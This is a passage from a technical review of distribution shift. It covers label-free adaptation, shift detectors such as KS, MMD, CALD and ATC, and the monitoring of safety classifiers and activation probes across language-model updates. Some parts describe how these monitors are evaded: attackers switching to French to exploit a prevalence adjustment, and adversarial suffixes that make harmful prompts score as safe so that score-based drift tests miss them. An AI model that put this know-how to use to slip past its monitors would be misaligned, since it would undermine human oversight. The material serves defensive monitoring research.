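The independence condition can't simply be dropped. Suppose a stable and an unstable feature are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one population, an input is positive if both features are 1, and in the other, it is positive if the stable feature is 1 and the unstable one is 0. The unlabelled inputs have the same distribution in both populations, and the stable feature predicts the label equally well, but the unstable feature is associated with opposite labels. No procedure can tell these populations apart without labels. Milder violations may do little harm, as SFB still reached 88.6%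 on a synthetic test that broke this condition, compared with 69.6% for a classifier trained to ignore the unstable feature.

SFB requires a stable, calibrated predictor, which Eastwood and colleagues call perhaps the greatest challenge in using the method. An error in that predictor affects the pseudo-labels, the correction and the final combination.

SFB performed best on data built to suit it. On coloured digits with the correlation between colour and label reversed, an ordinarily trained model was 27.9% accurate, the stable predictor 70.6% and SFB 88.1%, close to the 89.9% of a model trained on labels from the new conditions. In a separate comparison, adaptation without correction or calibration reached 78.0%, and adding both raised this to 84.9%. Repeating the process for five rounds, with the improved predictions as new pseudo-labels, gave 88.7%. However, the researchers chose the training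 settings based on performance under the test conditions. They describe this as far from ideal, and an operator without labels couldn't do it.

The gains on more natural images were smaller. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. When trained on three styles and tested on the fourth, SFB averaged 81.2% accuracy, compared with 78.8% before adaptation and 78.0% for ordinary training. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from hospitals with different staining methods, SFB detected tumours with 90.3% accuracy and ordinary training with 90.2%. A lower learning rate and a shorter training run had raised the accuracy of ordinary training from about 70% to 90%, so tuning mattered far more than adaptation.

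### When the prevalence changes as well

SFB's definition of a stable feature rules out many changes in prevalence. When pneumonia becomes more common, patients with the same signs are more likely to have it, so those signs are no longer stable in this sense.

Suppose the signal feature matches the label 75% of the time, the two classes are equally common in training, and the prevalence of the positive class then rises to 90%. The old predictor still outputs 75% or 25%, and SFB takes its average output over the new inputs, 60%, as the new prevalence. If the nuisance feature now matches the label 90% of the time, the best classifier with a 50% cut-off detects 97.5% of positive inputs. SFB detects only 67.5%, however many unlabelled inputs it uses, which is less than the 75% that the old predictor detects without adaptation.

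Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Should Bias be Eliminated?*, address this problem with a weaker assumption. They assume that the signal features keep their distribution within each class, while the prevalence and the nuisance features may change. Write c for the signal features and b for the nuisance features. If the two are independent given the label, then

log-odds(y given c and b) = log-odds(y given b) + [log-odds(y given c) − log-odds(y)].

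SFB combines its predictions in the same way, but Li and colleagues treat the bracket as a single quantity, which they learn in training and then freeze. The bracket measures how much more likely the signal features are in a positive input than in a negative one, which doesn't depend on the prevalence. Li and colleagues also measure h₀ and h₁ on labelled training data instead of estimating them from predictions on the new inputs. In the example, h₀ and h₁ both remain 0.625 after the prevalence rises, so the correction recovers the right probability for each value of the nuisance feature and detection reaches 97.5%.

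Their full method adds two parts. A generative network learns to separate signal from nuisance features, and a set of classifiers, one for each training environment, predicts the label from the nuisance features. The method weights each classifier by how closely a new image resembles that classifier's environment. They compared the full method with SFB on PACS and two larger benchmarks, Office-Home and DomainNet, which also test a model on a style of image it has not seen.

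| Benchmark | Ordinary training | SFB | Li and colleagues | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 78.0% | 81.2% | 83.4% | 81.5% |
| Office-Home | 67.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 71.7% |
| DomainNet | 40.9% | 43.5% | 44.8% | 44.6% |

The method had the highest average on all three benchmarks, but it beat the best competitor on the two larger ones by only 0.2 or 0.3 points. The comparison with SFB also doesn't isolate the effect of how the method treats prevalence, because its other parts may account for some of the improvement.

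The theory also requires at least one more training environment than there are nuisance dimensions to guarantee that the network separates the two kinds of features. Training on three PACS styles therefore covers at most two nuisance dimensions, and an image's style probably has more. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are difficult to verify and recommend testing whether the learned signal and nuisance features are independent. A weak signal predictor adds to the risk because their error bound divides the squared estimation errors by (h₀ + h₁ − 1)², which multiplies them by 16 in the example.

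### Discarding nuisance features or adapting to them

Many researchers prefer to train the classifier to ignore nuisance features. Invariant risk minimisation looks for features on which the same final classifier is optimal in every training environment. A simpler method trains on equal numbers of examples from each combination of label and nuisance value, so that the nuisance feature no longer helps predict the label.

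An invariant classifier needs no reference sample, and its accuracy doesn't depend on a correlation that the operator has to keep estimating. Sun and colleagues cite a proof that, under certain conditions, such a classifier has the best worst-case performance over all changes in the correlation. The main condition is that the label, but not the nuisance, affects a set of features that contains all the evidence for the label. This condition fails where signal and nuisance share the same directions, as in the aero-engine images of the previous section.

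In the hospital example, the invariant classifier misses 79 of the 500 ill patients wherever the clinic is. After the clinic moves to B, the adapted classifier misses only 56 in total, but it misses 38% of ill patients at A, where pneumonia is now rare, compared with 16% for the invariant classifier. If the clinic moves back to A before the operator updates the estimate, the adapted classifier misses 156 patients.

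Accuracy is not the only reason to exclude a nuisance feature. Glocker and colleagues argue that information about sex in X-ray representations can bias diagnoses. Sun and colleagues reply that using this information correctly can benefit every group, but they accept that using such information may be forbidden and that any benefit needs to be shown in practice.

Invariance lowers accuracy when the signal features are ambiguous. On coloured digits with the correlation reversed, it lowers accuracy by about 18 points, from 88.1% to 70.6%. Training for invariance can also fail to remove the right features. In Li and colleagues' comparison on DomainNet, invariant risk minimisation averaged 33.9%, 7 points below ordinary training.

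Training on balanced combinations without adapting afterwards is a reasonable compromise for an operator worried about rare groups. When Sun and colleagues used their model this way, it raised worst-group accuracy over ordinary training by about 3 to 4 points on CelebA and Waterbirds, 8 on MultiNLI and 11 on CivilComments. The operator still needs nuisance labels for training but doesn't have to estimate the new frequencies.

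The case for this compromise is stronger if someone is trying to evade the monitor. Suppose only 0.1% of the French prompts sent to the text monitor are harmful, compared with 1% of all prompts. Adjusting for this difference subtracts 2.3 from the log-odds of every French prompt, which has the same effect as raising the threshold for French by 0.77. The share of harmful French prompts that the monitor detects falls from 75% to 46%. The adjustment reduces false alarms as long as attackers rarely write in French. But an attacker who notices the difference can switch to French, and the monitor will then miss more than half of the attacks until the operator updates the frequencies.

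## Detecting a shift without labels

An operator can update an offset or a set of class frequencies only after noticing that something has changed. Without labels, the evidence has to come from the inputs, the features a network computes, or the scores. With enough data, statistical tests can detect very small differences in all three. But an operator needs to know whether the monitor now misses more harmful inputs, and a difference in distribution is poor evidence of that.

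### Testing the scores

The simplest test divides the difference between the old and new mean scores by its standard error. At the 5% level, it raises an alarm if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares whole distributions instead. Its statistic is the largest difference, over all values z, between the share of old scores at or below z and the share of new scores at or below z. With n scores in each sample, the 5% critical value is about 1.36√(2/n).

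Suppose the operator of the text monitor has 100 old and 100 new benign scores, and an offset of 0.3 has raised the new ones, increasing the false-positive rate from 1% to 2.1%. The two true cumulative curves are at most 0.12 apart, while the KS test requires a measured gap of 0.19. Random variation widens the gap enough for the test to detect the offset only about 40% of the time. The test of means is just able to detect an offset of 0.3, which is 2.12 standard errors, but random variation limits its success rate to 56%. Reaching 80% takes about 175 scores from each period. It is easier to store a very large sample of old scores, after which 100 new ones give an 85% chance of detection.

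The KS test also responds to changes in shape that leave the mean unchanged. When the standard deviation of the benign scores grows from 1 to 1.3, the cumulative curves differ by at most 0.06, so the operator needs roughly 900 scores from each period just for the true gap to equal the critical value.

With large samples, a test can also flag shifts that barely affect the classifier. With 10,000 scores from each period, an offset of 0.03 is statistically significant, although it raises the false-positive rate only from 1% to 1.08%. The most damaging change to the text monitor is much harder to detect. When the mean score of harmful prompts falls from 3 to 1.5, the monitor misses most of them, but harmful prompts are so rare that the cumulative score distributions over all prompts differ by at most 0.0055. This difference doesn't exceed the KS critical value until each sample contains about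 120,000 prompts.

### Testing the features

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares inputs or features with many dimensions. It uses a similarity measure that equals 1 for two identical inputs and approaches 0 as they move apart. The squared MMD is

One measure of the shift between old and new inputs that needs no labels is (average similarity of two old inputs) + (average similarity of two new inputs) − 2 × (average similarity of an old and a new input).

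If pairs within each sample have an average similarity of 0.50 and pairs across the samples 0.45, the statistic is 0.10. If both samples come from the same distribution, its expected value is zero. The operator finds the critical value by repeatedly shuffling which inputs count as old and which as new, and recalculating the statistic each time.

The operator can also train a domain classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, using half of the data for training and the other half for testing. If it does better than chance on the test half, the old and new inputs differ. With 100 test inputs, it has to classify at least 59 correctly to reach the 5% level in a one-sided test. For the offset of 0.3, even the best possible classifier of the scores would be right only 56% of the time.

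In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They created shifts by adding noise, rotating and zooming images, removing examples of one class, and generating adversarial images. The most sensitive method overall ran one KS test per class on an existing classifier's predicted probabilities, with a stricter critical value to account for multiple tests. It detected 47% of the shifts with 100 new images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. The domain classifier detected 21%, 51% and 67% at the same sample sizes. MMD on raw pixels detected 28% with 100 images and 55% with 1,000.

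This is convenient for an operator who already has a classifier, but Rabanser and colleagues point out that inputs can change while a reduced representation of them stays the same. They therefore don't present the method as a defence against attackers.

Some of the detected shifts were harmless. The test flagged a shift in photographs of objects taken from different angles, although the classifier handled the new angles well. Even the standard training and test sets of digits differed significantly. Sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred.

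To find out whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the inputs that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new and checking the original classifier on them. They needed labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the inputs in the sample. But this procedure selects the most unusual new inputs, so it may miss harmful prompts that score lower than before but look ordinary.

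### Separating harmful shifts from harmless ones

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) measured how often detectors raise alarms when accuracy has barely fallen in *When to Trust a PFN*. They tested two prior-fitted networks (PFNs), TabPFN and TabICL, on 14 datasets with known shifts. A PFN is trained on millions of synthetic tables. Given a new labelled table and some unlabelled rows, it predicts the missing labels without further training. The researchers classified a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, a threshold that split the datasets equally.

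On Adult Income, one of the harmless datasets, accuracy rose by 9.4 points under the shift, but 12 of the 15 existing detectors raised an alarm on every batch. MMD also did so on four other harmless datasets.

Nguyen and colleagues' own method, CALD, tests how easily the model can be made to contradict its predictions on the new batch. It needs a small set of labelled old examples, which serve as anchors. For each batch, CALD does the following:

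1. Record the model's predictions for the unlabelled inputs.
2. Fine-tune the last part of the model for 50 steps, rewarding correct answers on the anchors and disagreement with the recorded predictions on the batch.
3. Measure the loss on the anchors.
4. Raise an alarm if this loss is lower than in 95% of earlier runs on batches of old inputs.

A low anchor loss is the warning sign of a shift. On familiar inputs, the model is usually confident and correct, so changing its answers conflicts with answering the anchors correctly, and the anchor loss stays high. On inputs where the model is uncertain, it can change its answers without disturbing the anchors, so the loss can be low.

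The gradients show how this works. Let g_a be the gradient of the anchor loss, g_e the gradient of the disagreement loss, and η the step size. One step changes the anchor loss by approximately

−η‖g_a‖² − η(g_a · g_e).

If ‖g_a‖² is 1, the anchor loss falls at the same rate as it would without the disagreement term when g_a · g_e is zero, but at only a fifth of that rate when g_a · g_e is −0.8. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the expected anchor loss is lower under a sufficiently severe shift. The condition in their theorem held on none of the ten benchmarks where they estimated it, although the predicted difference in the gradients appeared on nine.

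The table gives average alarm rates over the seven datasets of each kind. All detectors had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% on unshifted data.

| Detector | Alarms on harmless shifts | Alarms on harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 83% | 94% |
| Test on predicted probabilities | 53% | 88% |
| Highest predicted probability | 55% | 95% |
| GradOrth, which uses gradients | 36% | 76% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 53% | 77% |
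| CALD with TabICL | 43% | 95% |

CALD with TabICL has the best combination here, but it is only modestly better than the highest predicted probability, which needs no fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues make a stronger case for CALD partly by quoting the better of the two models for each dataset, which an operator couldn't pick without knowing the result.

CALD still raised alarms on at least 98% of the batches from Bank Marketing and 92% of those from a diabetes dataset. Whether the Bank Marketing alarms were false depends on the cut-off for harm. Accuracy there fell by 4.4 points, and an operator who cares about a loss of that size would consider the alarms correct. On the diabetes data, accuracy rose by 2.3 points.

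The false-alarm guarantee is also weaker than the nominal 5%. With 50 calibration runs, the bound is 5% plus 1/51, or about 7%, and it holds only if the settings are fixed in advance. In the main experiment, the researchers chose the step size for each dataset using known shifted data, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the results in the table. They report similar average detection with a fixed step size.

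Detectors of this kind can't track harm perfectly because they respond to movement anywhere among the inputs, while accuracy changes only if inputs move into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes. Suppose a classifier's error rate is 5% on topics A and B and 25% on topic C. Moving 30% of the traffic from A to C lowers accuracy by 6 points, but moving it from A to B leaves accuracy unchanged, although the two shifts may look equally large. In a controlled experiment, CALD mostly ignored a small harmless translation of the inputs but raised alarms for larger ones.

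### Estimating accuracy from confidence

An operator can also try to estimate the new accuracy directly instead of testing for a shift. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed a method for this, average thresholded confidence (ATC), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). ATC uses labelled old data to choose a confidence threshold such that the share of old inputs below it equals the old error rate. The share of new inputs below the same threshold is the estimated new error rate. For example, if the old error rate was 10% and 10% of old inputs had a confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 18% of new inputs fall below 0.7, ATC estimates the new accuracy at 82%.

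For the text monitor, the confidence is the distance between a score and the threshold. The old error rate is 1.24%, and 1.24% of scores lie within 0.204 of the threshold. The table shows ATC's estimates for several of the changes discussed earlier.

| Change | Estimated error | True error | Harmful prompts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 1.2% | 75% |
| All scores rise by 0.8 | 5.1% | 6.4% | 93% |
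| All scores fall by 0.8 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 45% |
| Mean harmful score falls to 1.5 | 1.2% | 1.8% | 20% |
| New cluster of scores from an attack | 2.3% | 3.4% | 75% |
| Same cluster from the security course | 2.3% | 7.9% | 75% |

ATC does reasonably well with an upward offset. With a downward offset, it correctly estimates that accuracy has improved, although the monitor now misses more than twice as many harmful prompts. A perfect estimate of overall accuracy would be just as misleading, because 99% of prompts are benign. In the next row, the estimate doesn't change even though the monitor misses most of the harmful prompts it used to catch.

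The last two rows illustrate an impossibility result. Garg and colleagues prove that an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy can be determined only if the assumptions about the shift determine the new probability of each label given the input. Assuming either covariate shift or label shift is sufficient, but the two can imply different error rates for the same unlabelled inputs, so a method that is right under one can be wrong under the other.

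ATC can still be useful where its unstated assumption roughly holds. In Garg and colleagues' experiments on image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. However, its accuracy depends on the confidence measure. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested estimators on a cardiac classification task with synthetic shifts, using only the two rarest classes. ATC's estimate was off by 3.2 points on average when the confidence measure was the highest predicted probability, and by 18.8 when it was an energy score.

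*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that such failures occur because many estimators take all their evidence from the model under evaluation. A shift that biases the model's predictions also biases the estimate. The paper proposes adding evidence from a second, more general model. This could help with an offset that affects only the first model, but the second may have its own biases on the new inputs.

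### When labels and a few features change together

Most estimators assume either covariate shift or label shift. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) introduced a less restrictive assumption, sparse joint shift, in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*. The label and up to m features may change together in any way, but the distribution of the remaining features given the label and those m features stays the same. With m = 0, this is label shift.

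In the two-hospital example, the lung clinic's move changes how ill patients are distributed between the hospitals. At each hospital, the signs of pneumonia keep the same distribution among ill patients and among healthy ones. The average sign value across all patients stays at 1.0, but it falls from 1.6 to 0.4 at hospital A and rises from 0.4 to 1.6 at B. Since the average is 0 for healthy patients and 2 for ill ones, the share of ill patients has fallen from 80% to 20% at A and risen from 20% to 80% at B. The operator can weight the old labelled scans to match these shares and measure the loss of accuracy without new labels. The classifier's accuracy on the weighted scans is 69%, which is its true accuracy after the move.

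The operator here knew which feature to examine, but Chen and colleagues' method, SEES, can be used when the shifted features are unknown. It searches for weights that depend only on the label and at most m features and that make the old inputs, once weighted, match the new ones. It then uses these weights to estimate the classifier's performance on the new data, and the selected features suggest what changed.

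By the theorem, the new distribution is identifiable if the features still distinguish between the labels after we remove both the ones that shifted and any other set of up to m features that might have shifted instead. This can't work if more than half of the features may shift, because none may be left. On datasets with natural shifts, SEES reduced the error in estimated performance by up to 66% compared with standard approaches.

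Chen and colleagues' assumption fits a change in who uses a system better than it fits a fault in the data. If the clinic moved and, at the same time, a new scanner at hospital A made every scan look healthier, the calculation above would underestimate the number of ill patients there. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that research on performance estimation has mostly relied on strong assumptions about where a change originates. The paper addresses population changes and data-quality problems that occur together.

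### Monitoring a safety classifier as prompts arrive

A running monitor receives its inputs one after another, so the operator has to decide how often to test and which inputs to compare. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, applied a KS test to the scores of four safety classifiers. After every prompt, the test compares a classifier's most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference, its first 100 or 200 scores. To set the alarm threshold, Leong recorded the largest KS statistic in each of 50 streams without a shift and took the 97th percentile of these maxima.

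Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The five kinds of shift included paraphrases, known jailbreaks and prompts with adversarial suffixes. Leong counted a detection only if the system raised an alarm after the shift began and raised none on a paired stream without a shift. By this measure, the system succeeded in 694 of 800 runs, or 86.8%. It eventually raised an alarm on every shifted stream, so all the failures were false alarms. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 prompts.

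These results are less impressive than they sound because the shifted prompts were mostly harmful, so the share of harmful prompts jumped from zero to nearly 100%. Such a jump is easy to detect and need not reduce the classifier's accuracy. The detection delay also depends largely on the window size. In a related test with one of the classifiers, the alarm threshold was a gap of 0.29, which about 30 new scores in a window of 100 are enough to reach if they lie far from the old ones.

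A smaller change is much harder to detect. In a simulation where shifted prompts made up a constant share of the traffic, the KS test detected the change in 80% of streams only when that share was at least 20%. CUSUM, a test that adds up small deviations over time, detected a share of 4% after about 930 prompts. But when Leong tried CUSUM on varied harmless traffic, its false-alarm rate reached 100% in one run and hardly changed in another, and he did not find out why.

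A test on a classifier's scores can miss an attack that fools the classifier. Leong selected 22 prompts with suffixes optimised to make one classifier score them as safe. With the suffixes intact, the prompts scored close to 0.01, like harmless prompts, and the test on that classifier's scores missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs. There were also very few prompts for windows of this size. Another classifier still scored most of the prompts as harmful, but the test on its scores detected them in only 14 of 40 runs.

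When Leong mixed ordinary traffic (general conversation, creative writing and computer code) into the harmless prompts, the KS test's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm threshold on a representative sample of this traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

Leong also tested what a system could do after an alarm. He used conformal prediction, which gives each prompt a set of plausible labels and abstains unless the set contains exactly one. The target was 90% coverage, meaning the set should contain the correct label for 90% of prompts. On known jailbreaks, coverage fell to 55.5% for Llama Guard and 69.0% for ShieldGemma.

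The adaptation gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new prompts. A domain classifier supplies the weights, but with thousands of features it separated old examples from new prompts perfectly and gave every old example the same minimal weight. Reducing the features to 32 dimensions fixed this, and coverage recovered to 88.5% and 89.5%.

Coverage alone is weak evidence that the classifier has become useful again, because a prediction set that contains both "harmful" and "harmless" always includes the correct label. Leong did not measure how often the adapted system abstained. The weighting method also assumes covariate shift, but the old examples were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the test changed the prevalence of harmful examples as well as the wording.

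### Testing repeatedly without accumulating false alarms

A test's 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single run. If the operator runs the test every day on independent samples, the chance of at least one false alarm exceeds 50% after two weeks and is practically 100% after a year. An anytime-valid test limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

The usual test is a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. It starts with one unit of money and places each bet before the next observation arrives. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, so the money doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1/20, so a test that raises an alarm at 20 units has a lifetime false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

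*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) uses this idea in PITMonitor, which checks for changes in calibration. For each prediction, PITMonitor calculates where the outcome fell in the predicted distribution. If a model predicts a temperature of 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 2 and the temperature is actually 22, the outcome is at the 84th percentile. PITMonitor ranks this percentile among the earlier ones and bets that new ranks will fall where recent ranks have been common. If ranks fall into ten equal bins and the next rank lands in a bin that held 20% of past ranks, the money doubles.

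The time of the change is unknown, so PITMonitor spreads its initial unit over all possible starting times, with weight 1/(t(t + 1)) on time t. This makes late changes harder to detect. A series of bets that starts after 1,000 observations must grow about 20-million-fold to raise an alarm by itself, which takes 25 doublings instead of five. In tests on synthetic data, PITMonitor's detection rate was close to that of the best existing methods, but it took much longer to detect changes that affected only part of the input space.

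PITMonitor needs the observed outcome for every prediction. Weather services get these outcomes automatically, but the operator of a safety monitor doesn't, and reviewing alerts reveals the outcomes only for flagged prompts.

The operator could bet on the scores alone, which requires no labels, but the test then detects changes in the scores, not in calibration. Leong also tried this. The guarantee requires knowing the true average score under the old conditions, and estimating it from 500 scores raised the false-alarm rate in simulations from at most 0.8% to as much as 4.5%. Given the same 500 reference scores, the KS test detected the shifts after 27.5 prompts on average, compared with 35.7 for the betting test.

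Anytime validity also doesn't limit false alarms when harmless traffic changes by itself, because the null hypothesis that nothing has changed is then false. In Khilar's *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), thresholds set once on early weeks for a nominal 1% false-alarm rate triggered alarms in 12% of later ordinary weeks.

For long deployments, Leong recommends updating the reference as new traffic arrives. This reduces alarms from ordinary drift, but it can conceal a slow decline. If the text monitor's scores fall steadily by 0.8 over a year, they are only about 0.06 lower than they were four weeks earlier, and an 80% chance of detecting that difference takes more than 4,000 scores from each period. Comparison with a fixed sample from the day the operator set the threshold would show the whole 0.8, so that sample is worth keeping alongside the updated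 reference.

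## Safety probes kept in place after a language model is updated

A probe reads a language model's internal activations, so its inputs shift when a developer updates the model, even if users keep sending exactly the same prompts. Unlike the clinic or the factory, the operator can run stored prompts through both versions of the model and compare the probe's scores, which rules out a change in the mix of prompts as the cause of any difference.

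Companies already use such probes. Kramár and colleagues, whom Shire and Kim cite, say their research informed misuse monitors in user-facing versions of Google's Gemini. Shire and Kim tested what happens if the operator keeps the probe and its threshold unchanged through an update, which they assume and do not document as a practice. Their probe averages one layer's activations over the prompt, standardises each feature and computes a linear score. They trained it on the old model with equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, chose the layer where it ranked prompts best, and set the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then applied the probe to the updated model without changing anything else.

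### How far the operating point moves

The study covers 16 updates between public versions of models with up to 9 billion parameters. Shire and Kim tested two of the updates on two sets of prompts and the other 14 on one, which gives 18 cells. In the nine raw-text cells, both versions receive the bare prompt, and most updates turn a base model (one trained only to continue text) into one that follows instructions. In the nine chat-format cells, instruction-tuned models receive each prompt in their usual chat template, and most updates replace one tuned version with another. The table shows five of the 18 cells, and its second column gives the average ratio of the new false-positive rate to the old one.

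| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Detection before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first tuned version | 5.9 | 71.0%, 89.8% | 0.973, 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Tulu-3-8B, first to second tuning stage | 0.78 | 82.5%, 77.8% | 0.987, 0.986 |
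| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, the largest increase in the study, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. AUROC changed by no more than that in any other cell. If benign scores were normally distributed, an offset of about 1.3 standard deviations would raise the false-positive rate by this much.

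Shire and Kim call a cell damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubles or at least halves. The rate doubled in eight of the nine raw-text cells. Among the chat-format cells, it doubled in two and more than halved in one. The two groups differ in both the kind of update and the prompt format, so the comparison can't show which of these matters. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network made little difference, and the rate still doubled in seven of the nine raw-text cells.

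Detection rose in all ten cells where the false-positive rate doubled, so the harm there was extra false alarms. The last row of the table is far worse for a monitor. The probe missed 635 of every 1,000 harmful prompts, up from 262, while false alarms fell to about a twentieth of their old level. As with the spam filter's downward offset, the reviewers' queue would look cleaner than before. Shire and Kim rightly don't infer from a single cell how often updates have this effect. The direction of the error may also depend on which activations the probe uses. When they used the activations at the last position of the prompt instead of an average over the user's message, the false-positive rate more than halved in two further cells. But they also reselected the layers for that analysis, so the change of position may not fully explain the result.

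The relative change in the false positive rate is smaller when the target rate is higher. With the threshold set for 5% false positives, the rate doubled in five cells and more than halved in one. Much of this difference comes from the shape of the score distribution. If scores are normally distributed, an offset of 0.3 standard deviations raises a 1% rate to 2.1%, but a 5% rate only to 8.9%.

The average over ordinary benign prompts can also hide a larger rise in false alarms on difficult ones. The XSTest test set includes 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous requests. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe flagged these prompts 2.2 times as often as before, but ordinary benign prompts only 1.2 times as often. A probe on a middle layer of Mistral flagged 5% of XSTest's safe prompts before the base model was instruction-tuned and 48% after.

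### The two-moment model

The updated models still contain the evidence that the probes need, but the old probe has trouble because that evidence now produces different scores. When Shire and Kim trained new probes on the updated models, AUROC changed by a median of only +0.002. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports a similar result on OLMo-3 for probes that classify statements by truth. Post-training (the tuning that follows a model's initial training on text) lowered the error of these probes for every number of training labels.

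Shire and Kim therefore asked whether the mean and the standard deviation of the benign scores are enough to explain the change. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be these two moments before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the moments after it. The two-moment model converts each old benign score f(x) into

f̃(x) = μ₁ + (f(x) − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀,

and counts how many converted scores reach the old threshold. This keeps the old distribution's shape, including any long tail, but moves and stretches it.

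Suppose an update raises the mean benign score of the text monitor from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2. A benign prompt that scored 1.52 before the update now scores 2.326, the threshold, so the 6.4% of benign prompts that used to score above 1.52 are now false positives. If only the mean had changed, the false-positive rate would be 3.4%. Re-centring the scores would correct the mean but not the wider spread, leaving a rate of 2.6%, compared with 1% before the update.

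Shire and Kim recorded their predictions for the chat-format updates in their own repository before any evaluation scores existed. They tested the two-moment model on seven layers for each of the nine updates, giving 63 cells. It matched the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of the cells, compared with 73.0% for a pure offset. However, most of the rates had hardly moved, which made them easy to match. Among the 22 cells whose rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the two-moment model succeeded in 77.3% and the offset in 40.9%. The gap was wider among the raw-text cells whose rates had moved, where the two succeeded in 85.8% and 26.7%, respectively. Shire and Kim had not registered that comparison in advance.

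The model can explain the changes only after an update, because it calculates the false-positive rate on a set of prompts from the new scores of those same prompts. It is still good evidence that re-centring alone is too simple for many updates. *Rankings Survive, Scales Drift*, the anonymous submission that proves no function of unlabelled scores can be calibrated for every update, reports a somewhat different finding. It is under review for ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference. According to Shire and Kim, it finds that post-training mostly shifts the scores of probes that predict the errors of models for images and text by a constant. The tasks and models are different, so both findings may be right.

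Shire and Kim also fine-tuned the Mistral base model themselves to see which training causes an offset. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. One run used Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, and another used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences. After 25 training steps, the average benign activation had moved 29 standard deviations with Alpaca and 51 with the safety data. By the offset identity, only the part of this movement along the probe's weights affects the average score. That part was about −0.04 with Alpaca and +2.1 with the safety data, although the angle between the movement and the weights was close to 90 degrees in both runs.

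Across all layers, the false-positive rate was more than five times as far off target in the safety-trained versions, measured on a logarithmic scale. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves benign prompts towards the side that the probe associates with harm. The errors were larger after 25 training steps than after 100 or 400. Each version comes from a single training run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

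### Checking the probe without new labels

The estimated-rate check turns the same two moments into an alarm. After an update, the operator scores the stored benign prompts that originally set the threshold T and calculates

G = Φ̄((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Φ̄((T − μ₀)/σ₀),

where Φ̄(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution above z. G estimates the ratio of the new false-positive rate to the old one. In the example above, it is 6.4%/1% = 6.4. Shire and Kim average G over five versions of the probe and raise an alarm if it is at least 2 or at most 0.5. They need no new labels, but the stored prompts have to be known to be benign.

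The estimated-rate check was compared with several others on 156 raw-text cells, one for each layer examined. On average, about 103 of these cells were damaged. The estimated-rate check used separate prompts from those that determined whether a cell was damaged. The AUROC rule raises an alarm if AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70.

| Check | Damaged cells flagged (sensitivity) | Undamaged cells cleared (specificity) |
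|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 47.9% | above 89.8% |
| Estimated-rate check | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored benign prompts above T | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The AUROC rule misses nearly everything because the damage barely affects the ranking. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, by contrast, flags many changes that the operator might reasonably ignore. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new scores, its critical value corresponds to an offset of only about 0.15, which raises a false-positive rate from 1% to 1.5%. The rate doesn't double until the offset reaches 0.27.

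Average thresholded confidence separated damaged from undamaged cells slightly better than the estimated-rate check did (AUROC 0.965 versus 0.952). Its low sensitivity therefore comes from its alarm level, and a different level might make it competitive.

Similarity between the old and new activations also poorly predicted probe errors. Between the Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 base models, a standard similarity measure was at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer, yet the false-positive rate tripled.

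The check in the last row of the table is the simplest, and it did about as well as the estimated-rate check. An operator with 1,000 stored benign prompts expects 10 to reach the threshold and can see whether the number has become 20 or 5. With 100 prompts, the operator expects only one, so the mean and standard deviation should be more informative than a count.

The estimated-rate check's performance varied between updates, which the average figures don't show. For the Qwen2.5 update, it caught about one damaged layer in three. For the update from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1, it flagged two of the three undamaged layers as damaged.

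### Repairing the threshold or the activations

Shire and Kim compared four kinds of repair, none of which needs new labels:

- The threshold re-set chooses a new threshold from the updated model's scores on benign prompts.
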